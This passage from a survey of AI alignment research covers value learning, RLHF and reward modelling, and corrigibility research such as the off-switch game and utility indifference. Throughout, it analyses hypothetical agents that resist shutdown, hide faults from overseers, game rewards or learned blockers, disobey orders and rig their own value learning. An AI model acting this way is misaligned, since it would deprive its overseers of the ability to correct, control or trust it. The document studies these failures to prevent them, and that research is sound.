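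His Arbital essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a range. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants in the very long run, in enough detail that if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow learner works out what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only what the person would recognise as a mistake. If Ana asks a narrow robot for coffee, it makes coffee, and perhaps warns her that the milk is sour. An ambitious robot might hide the coffee beans because it has decided that she would be happier in ten years' time without caffeine.

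### Why more data does not make the ambitious version easy

Christiano's doubts about the ambitious version come from his "easy goal inference problem". For example, with a complete table of what a chess player would do, a machine could play exactly as well as she does. To play better, it would have to infer that she wants to win and that giving away her queen was a blunder. No rules define success in running a city the way the rules of chess define winning.

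Christiano thought that describing how people fall short of their goals would probably be as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people and imitate experts well, but not this description. He thought cognitive science might supply the description one day, but was more likely to show that the question of how people fall short of their goals had no clear meaning.

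In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah assumed unlimited data, which he took to include records of what a person does in any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there. A reader objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and adding new experiences to their real memories. But the values learned this way could still depend on which moral arguments the person heard, as they could in Yudkowsky's scheme.

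### The case for narrow learning

The main objection to narrow learning is that it doesn't safeguard long-term outcomes. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. A system that only helps with today's tasks can't judge what such a plan would lead to.

Christiano replied that people have some clear goals that are useful whatever they ultimately want, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding their own values better. He argued that a narrow learner could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave people to decide later what the resources are for. It could also help people deliberate by removing errors they would want to avoid, and they could then define a good outcome as one they would approve of after long thought. He added that people with very capable assistants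 might make sophisticated long-term plans themselves.

The first reply depends on the machine having a sound idea of control. An assistant that makes its owner rich while choosing everything he reads has arguably taken control from him. Christiano accepted that a machine would have to learn this concept well, but thought it could keep asking people as circumstances changed. The second reply is open to the same doubts about whether reflection leads to any particular result.

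None of the replies fully addresses what happens when many assistants work at once. Suppose every shop in a town has an assistant that helps it win customers from the others. Each owner may approve of every step, and the town may still end up in a state none of them wanted. Christiano claimed only that good narrow learning would make the larger problem much simpler, and said that nobody yet understood the relationship between the two very well.

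### When it costs something to see a reward

Narrow learning needs a great deal of human judgment, so Evans and his collaborators at FHI looked for ways to use less of it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, describes an agent that always receives its reward but incurs a penalty for finding out how large it was. The penalty represents the time of the person who judges what the agent did.

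In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its aim is to minimise its regret over *n* rounds, which is the expected value of

Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + *c*Qₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward the agent gets in round *t*, and *c* is the cost of looking. Qₜ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a robot makes Ana 100 drinks. Her favourite is worth 0.7 to her, but the robot always makes one worth 0.5. It also asks for her opinion ten times, at a cost of 0.1 each. Its regret is 100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 21.

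The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because information is worth less when fewer rounds remain. Knowing when to stop is difficult. A single answer rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers one question at a time will calculate that asking has no value and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues had the agent estimate how many questions in a row it would take to change which option looks best. If the estimate is ten and each question carries a penalty of 2, the agent asks only when it expects to lose more than about 20 by never asking again. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked more reliably across different penalties.

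The researchers also tested agents that move between states. In one test, the agent had to walk down a corridor that forked at the end. Rewards along the corridor couldn't affect its decisions, so it should have asked only about the two ends. Methods that estimated the value of each question separately did well here. They did worse in a plain chain of states, where they asked too often. When questions in the chain carried a large penalty, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues warned that their tests were not a rigorous evaluation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) later presented a method that plans actions and questions together by searching through possible futures.

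### Blocking disasters during training

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is hitting a pedestrian. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe". The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

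Losing a video game does no real harm, so the researchers had to define a catastrophe for each game. The catastrophes were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

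A large penalty without blocking did not work as well. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After an agent had avoided the forbidden area for long enough, further training weakened what it had learned about the area, and it went there again.

In Road Runner, the agent found a gap in its learned oversight. Dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker failed to prevent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

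The human time needed to train a Blocker is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. The agent was a beginner and attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000 observations, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. An overseer therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would require at least a year of watching.

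According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robots that learn from human intervention still generally rely on an operator to watch them, decide when to step in and provide the correction. The paper's method gives the last two tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the operator as a backup.

### Predicting what people would conclude after more thought

Blocking works when a person can recognise a disaster at a glance, but many judgments take longer. A student may like a video lecture after 30 seconds and change her mind after checking its facts for five hours. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans described an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after such slow judgment. Nobody can spend five hours on each of millions of actions, so the agent would have to predict what people would conclude.

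Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a joint project of FHI and Ought, tested whether people's quick judgments could help predict their deliberative ones. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments on two kinds of question. Some were estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, which volunteers had to make without looking anything up. The others were about claims by American politicians, which volunteers could research online. For each question, a volunteer gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice over the next few minutes.

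The researchers then trained several methods to predict the final probabilities. They measured the average squared error, so a prediction of 50% for someone who answered 90% scores 0.4² = 0.16. In the hardest test, they removed the slow judgments for 97% of the person-question pairs in the training data.

| Prediction method | Error on political claims | Error on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
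| Best method, all slow judgments available | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best method, 3% of slow judgments available | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Give the true answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Know the true answer, predict a typical response | 0.112 | 0.111 |

With all the data, the best method had 29% less error than always making the same guess for estimates, but only 10% less for political claims. With few slow judgments, the reductions fell to 19% and 7%. The best method with all the data ignored the question's wording and the person's identity. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it would have been useless for a new question.

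Evans and colleagues blamed much of this on their data. The slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones, most volunteers answered too few questions to reveal how they differed, and the dataset had too few questions for a program to learn which were hard. They concluded that the dataset was a poor test of the idea. The longest answers also took only a few minutes, much less time than the extended deliberation Christiano had in mind.

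The last two rows of the table show that a program that knew every correct answer and assumed people would find it did much worse than one that always guessed 50%. Language models can now answer many such questions far better than the programs of 2018 could. But an agent that aims for people's considered approval needs to know what a particular person would conclude, which is a different skill from knowing the right answer.

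### How reward modelling works

Reward modelling saves human time by training a model to predict people's judgments and letting the model supply the rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that it could work for fairly complex behaviour. Their method repeats these steps:

1. An agent acts in its environment, and the system cuts short clips from a recording of what it did.
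2. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to get higher scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour provides new clips.

The reward model gives a score to each moment, and the score of a clip is the sum over its moments. If clips A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

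P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

This is the noisily rational rule again, with α = 1 and clips in place of drinks. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to do a backflip. In clip A it gets halfway round, and the model gives the clip a score of 2. In clip B it falls over, and the clip gets a score of 1. The model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e² / (e² + e), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

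Training adjusts the scores to reduce the *loss*. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If they pick B, it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training changes the model more.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person chooses at random. When two clips' scores differ by 10, the basic formula gives the worse clip about a 0.005% chance of being chosen, and choosing it by mistake produces a loss of 10. The adjustment raises that chance to about 5% and lowers the loss to 3, so a single mistake distorts the model much less.

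Both versions allow only for random mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such methods, notes that ignoring a teacher's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences. If people reliably prefer flashier clips to better ones, the reward model will learn to reward flashiness, and more comparisons will make it more confident in that error. The formula is therefore a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed every learner needs.

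Contractors who knew nothing about the method supplied most of the comparisons. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Training an agent to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for it. A person only needed to recognise a backflip, not do one. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

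The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

### From Atari to language models

By 2018, Leike had moved from FHI to the AI company DeepMind. That year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a research programme based on reward modeling. The proposal assumed that a model can learn what a user intends accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

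The second assumption fails when people can't judge the result, as with a long program in machine code. Leike and colleagues suggested *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people to judge harder ones. Without help, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read every draft. Other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person could rate the draft from their reports. People would already have trained these helpers in the same way. The researchers didn't know whether small errors by the helpers would grow at each stage. If nobody thought to check some aspect of the novel, the writing agent might change it in any direction, as the machine in the village did with the drinking water.

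They also reported that when an Atari agent trained against a reward model that no longer received new comparisons, its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called such *reward gaming* "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", and a better reward model would reduce it. They distinguished it from *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. Preventing tampering requires secure software. Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee good behaviour, because training may not produce an agent that does what the model rewards.

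OpenAI then applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used people's comparisons of model outputs to fine-tune GPT-3, which had learned to predict text. Labellers judged the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT models more appropriate than GPT-3's, and the new models followed explicit instructions more reliably. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works the same way as the backflip training, but people compare written answers instead of clips.

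Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a common version, the language model maximises the average of

reward model's score − β × ln(probability of the output now / probability before)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3. The average of the logarithm is called the *KL divergence*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the reason for the penalty: the reward model gives a score to any string of words, including nonsense, and too much training can lead to nonsense that scores highly.

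### What later work found about its limits

The penalty slows this process but doesn't remove its cause. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) summarises evidence that training against a reward model first improves results, as judged by people, and eventually makes them worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model that looks accurate can fail because training changes the language model's answers, and therefore which answers the reward model has to judge.

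For example, suppose answers with references were usually more accurate in the original comparisons, so people preferred them. The reward model learns to give references a high score. The language model then starts to add twenty references to every answer, some of them invented. The reward model was not trained on answers like these and scores them very highly. New comparisons could correct the mistake, but only if people check the references.

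*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two later methods. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It is easier to use, but researchers have found over-optimisation with this method too, and developers have no reward model to inspect. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This needs fewer human labels, but the result depends on how good the principles are.

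Developers have also turned to rewards based on results that a program can verify, such as the answer to a math problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits such rewards with much of the success of recent reasoning models but says that reward hacking remains a problem. For example, a test suite can pass a program that does the wrong thing. No program can verify whether advice to a grieving friend was kind, so developers still depend on somebody's judgment for most of what people value.

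That judgment becomes less reliable as models improve. *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that people who know less than a model may mark down good answers they don't understand. Leike and colleagues designed recursive reward modelling for this situation, but it works only if the helper models' errors stay small. Written comments may also help, because they contain much more information than a choice between two answers. But a person who can't tell which answer is better will have trouble explaining what is wrong with either.

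These limits matter less for a modest goal. RLHF produces assistants that follow instructions well in situations similar to their training, which was the aim of narrow value learning. But even a narrow target becomes unsafe when a system over-optimises an imperfect model of it.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), also at FHI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI doesn't require a machine that knows and pursues everything people value. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually assumed a single rational agent maximising a utility function, an idea from idealised models of human decision-makers. He started instead from how people make AI systems.

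His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, summarize the argument. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. Technology would then improve itself without any one machine having to redesign itself. The result would be a set of services that could produce a new service for any task people wanted. Drexler considered this a form of general intelligence, because it could eventually learn to do anything.

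In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. To plan a new city, for example, one service might propose street layouts, another might estimate the traffic and a third might look for flaws, while people chose between the plans. The traffic service would only have to predict traffic, not judge how people should live.

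The agents that companies now deploy partly fit this description. AI increasingly helps with the research that produces them, and people usually give them tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip. Developers also use separate models to check the agents' work. None of these agents needed a complete account of human values to become useful.

In other ways they look more like the agents that Drexler hoped to avoid. One general model may both write software and negotiate refunds. It may also work for hours with a web browser and access to its user's accounts, which leaves few limits on how it carries out even a limited task. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that a single robot arm is much more constrained than an agent using the internet. An agent that books a trip has to know that its user would object if it emptied a savings account or lied to the airline. It needs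 broad knowledge of what people object to, but not a theory of the good life.

Customers also have reasons to loosen the limits. A company's owner could direct a dozen services and combine their results, or could tell one agent to increase profits and leave it alone for a month. The second option is much less work. Drexler showed that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a machine that pursues open-ended goals. But his slides describe the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and whether services stay bounded depends on what developers sell and what customers ask for.

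## Whether a system still learning its values will accept correction

Each of these approaches can leave a system with the wrong values, and people would then need to correct it or switch it off. Researchers at CHAI argued that a machine that is uncertain what people want has a reason to accept this, because a person who tries to switch it off probably knows something it doesn't. Researchers at MIRI and FHI doubted that this reason would still hold if the machine's design contained mistakes. They also warned that a machine still learning its values may avoid lessons that would give it a harder goal, or choose the teacher who will give it an easier one.

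### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues also wanted the system to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and to build new systems only if those are corrigible too.

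An agent that maximises a utility function U usually has a reason to resist correction, because it can expect a higher score on U if it keeps pursuing U than if someone replaces U. This is true even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. A penalty for deception doesn't remove this reason, because the agent can look for ways to influence people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

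"Corrigibility" studies a simple case in which a button tells the agent to shut down. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not prevent or cause the press. Any successors it builds should obey the button too. If no one presses the button, the agent should do its normal work.

For example, suppose the agent's work is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. If they press it, the agent gets a reward of *c* for shutting down. The agent can lower the chance of a press by hiding a fault or raise it by behaving alarmingly, but doing either reduces the value of its work to 9.

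| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Hides a fault | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Behaves alarmingly | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

The agent does best by hiding the fault if *c* is below 7.75, and by alarming its programmers into pressing the button if *c* is above 10.25. The less the agent loses by using these tricks, the closer both limits move to 10, the value of the work it would otherwise do. Designers would need to set *c* to that value, but LessWrong's entry on *utility indifference* points out that they can't foresee the best plans a system will find.

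Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a correction that uses the system's own estimates. In his scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. A chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off, and the designers make it very likely that they will. If they do go off, the AI's utility becomes

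*u* − (average *u* if they go off) + (average *u* if they fail)

where *u* is its original utility and both averages cover only outcomes with the same history up to the chance event. On average, the AI now values an explosion as much as a failure, so it gains nothing by seizing the detonator.

Indifference removes one reason for an AI to resist shutdown but gives it no reason to protect the detonator that makes shutdown possible. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, noted that an indifferent AI might dismantle the equipment if it needed raw materials.

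### The off-switch game

CHAI's researchers wanted to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a single decision in an assistance game. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. It tries to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know what the action is worth to them.

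Suppose Ana's robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of her old papers. Throwing them out has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of destroying something she needs, which would be worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | Average if the action would help | Average if it would harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
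| Waits, and Ana never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Waits, and Ana errs a quarter of the time | 7.5 | −5 | 5 |
| Waits, and Ana errs half the time | 5 | −10 | 2 |

If Ana makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than the 4 from acting at once only if *e* is below one third. If she errs half the time, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and the robot has no more reason to preserve the switch than to let itself be turned off at random.

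Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, the robot gains by waiting whenever it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit it would lose by switching itself off, here 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the expected harm it would risk by acting, here 0.2 × 20 = 4.

They also considered a noisily rational person, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

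σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to the value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Sensitivity here means how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. The robot gains most from waiting when it is very uncertain and the person is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. Sometimes it shouldn't wait at all. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should be fairly sure what to do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

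In the researchers' calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

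### When disobedience helps

After many orders from a person, a robot can eventually learn to choose better actions than the person would order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses a person's orders to infer what they want and acts on its best estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and it does better unless the person never errs. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are right. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot is larger when people give worse orders.

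If a system has the wrong model of a person's preferences, disobeying that person can do more harm than good. Suppose Alice's flight-buying assistant accounts for her preference for low prices and nonstop flights, but not for the possibility that she minds flying overnight. She tells it to buy a nonstop daytime flight for $8 instead of a nonstop overnight one for $6. None of the preferences it considers can explain the order, so it treats the order as a mistake and buys the overnight flight.

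In simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

They also devised a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the reward function that makes that order alone most likely, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that function. If it considers the right features, the action and the order should nearly always match. If they often differ, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features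 and did not hurt the others.

Milli and colleagues thought that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should favour obedience until they have better models of people.

### Errors the robot doesn't suspect

Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, thought that even this relied too much on the robot's model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of games and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which value applies. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54.

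The faulty robot is uncertain about what the person wants, but it expects at least 2 from the risky action either way, so it takes that action whatever the person says. It ignores even an order to shut down, because it values shutdown at 0. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games yield at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

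CHAI's theorems don't cover this robot because they assume that it draws correct conclusions from its evidence. Carey considered three repairs:

- **A built-in shutdown command.** The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version does so.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the correct one, and neither does anything useful.
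- **Indifference.** In the version Carey tested, the robot gets as much for shutting down as it expects from continuing once it reaches the point where the command works. It accepts shutdown if avoiding that point would cost it a little. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, the robot avoids it.

Carey also found a case where Milli and colleagues' test fails. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Each time it sees the person choose the good action, it records its prediction as correct, so it passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

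These examples show that the incentive can disappear, but not how often it would. A defender of CHAI's approach could make the robot allow for a sign error, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward as fallible evidence. Carey replied that designers would have to do this for everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. People need a shutdown button for when other safeguards have failed. He wanted a small module, simple enough to verify, that would stop the robot even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. He thought such a system could feasibly be described within CHAI's framework.

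### When there is nothing left to learn

The robot's reason to wait also weakens as it becomes more confident. If Ana's robot is 99% sure that throwing out the papers would help, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will wait only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely certain, it will go ahead without her if there is even a tiny chance that she errs.

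MIRI's version of this objection is the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to study people to find out the colour, but no reason to let them switch it off, because it would rather carry on with its plan.

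Soares and colleagues had given a similar example in 2015. Programmers build a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The system learns from people whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it still resists when the programmers try to stop it from drugging everyone.

One reply is that if a machine has correctly learned what people want, they lose little when it stops deferring to them. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepted that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but did not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. The reply works only if the machine's confidence is justified, and the paperclip AI's is not, because the possibilities it considers do not include what people really want. CHAI's argument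 covers only errors that the machine considers possible, and MIRI's researchers wanted protection against other errors too.

Keeping the machine permanently uncertain would not be enough to make it accept correction. It may never be able to tell whether Bob loves cigarettes or is giving in to temptation. If it expects him to ask for one in both cases, it learns nothing by waiting. The machine has a reason to wait only if it expects the person's decision to reveal something that could change its own decision.

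### Learners that avoid their lessons

A system that is still learning its values may also interfere with its own training. In Soares's example, a system gives high ratings to outcomes full of robots that imitate happy people. It predicts that more training will lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer robots. Fewer robots would be worse by its current ratings, so it may remove the part of itself that learns. Designers could try to protect that part, but Soares thought the protection would be hard to trust once the system understood its own workings.

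Armstrong analysed this danger with a thought experiment he called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that the right goal is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will choose three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while that of one cake is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

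If it asks, it will either bake one cake and count that as 1, or cause three deaths and count that as 3. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent should ask. But a badly designed agent may make the mistake of judging its future actions by its present, divided values, as Soares's system does. It then counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5, which makes asking worth only 1, so it doesn't ask.

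A better agent judges each future by the values it would have in that future, as Dewey's value learner does. It can still go wrong if it already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can count three deaths as 1.5, so it avoids asking. If baking were easier than killing, the agent would be eager to ask and might give something up to get the answer.

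Armstrong's solution was a rule he called *conservation of expected ethics*. The agent's current probability that each candidate utility function is correct must equal the average probability it expects to assign to that function later, whatever the agent does. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already. It can still learn, as long as it can't predict which way the answer will shift its probabilities.

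The rule also has to cover statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. Its expected score is 1.5. Someone is about to tell it that the right goal is the harder one, which would reduce the score to 1. On average, cake and death remain equally likely to be the right goal, so the simple rule allows the agent to avoid hearing this. Armstrong therefore required the probabilities to balance given any fact the agent might learn. He admitted that he didn't know how to build an agent that met this condition, and that the condition might be too strict to be useful.

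He also adapted utility indifference to changes of goal. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, its new utility is

*v* − (expected *v* if the switch happens) + (expected *u* if the switch fails)

For example, suppose a robot expects 10 from tidying, and someone tells it to cook, from which it expects 4. The robot now expects 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to avoid the instruction or to seek it. But before the instruction arrives, the robot places no value on cooking, so it would throw out all the food if that made the kitchen slightly tidier. Like the AI with the detonator, it also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that changes its goals.

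### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind extended this work to agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Their paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), defines two ways a learning process can be safe from manipulation by the agent.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | *w*) of each reward function R in each possible world *w*, such that for every history *h* of what the agent does and sees,

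P(R | *h*) = Σ_w P(R | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. From any point onwards, the average

Σₕ P(*h* | policy) × Σ_R P(R | *h*) × R

must be the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Suppose Ana shares her robot with her housemate, Ben. The robot will spend the day either tidying or cooking. Its reward will be 10 if its task is tidying and 4 if its task is cooking. It can ask either Ana or Ben which task to do, and the first answer determines the task.

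| What the robot knows beforehand | Expected reward from asking Ana | Expected reward from asking Ben | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana will say "tidy" and Ben will say "cook" | 10 | 4 | Riggable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 7 | 7 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 7 | 7 | Unriggable but influenceable |

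In the first case, the robot chooses its own task by choosing whom to ask. It would ask Ana even if reaching her reduced its reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 4. By the rewards for either task, this is worse than asking Ben, since it yields 9 instead of 10 for tidying and 3 instead of 4 for cooking. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable process never leads an agent that does best by its own calculations to accept a certain loss of this kind. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards would make the agent accept one.

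In the second case, Ana and Ben agree on the right task, and the robot only has to find out which one it is. In the third case, the robot can't favour tidying, but it can still affect the result. If Ana would say "tidy" and Ben would say "cook", the robot's choice of whom to ask determines the task, so no fact about the world settled it beforehand.

Such influence can matter even when the agent can't rig the average. Armstrong and colleagues imagined an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Whichever it chooses, the reward is equally likely to depend on a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

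Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, and so the same best behaviour, by allowing a large enough set of possible worlds. The new process may use strange reward functions, however. In the third case, if both housemates would say "tidy", the constructed reward is 1.5 times the tidying reward minus half the cooking reward. If they would disagree, it is half the tidying reward plus half the cooking reward. After Ana says "tidy", these average out to the ordinary tidying reward. The result shows that the two definitions are mathematically close, but it does not show that every unriggable process learns what people want.

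#### A counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues also showed how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Their example is an envelope like Bostrom's, which fails if the agent can replace the paper inside. They instead define the goal as whatever someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence about the goal.

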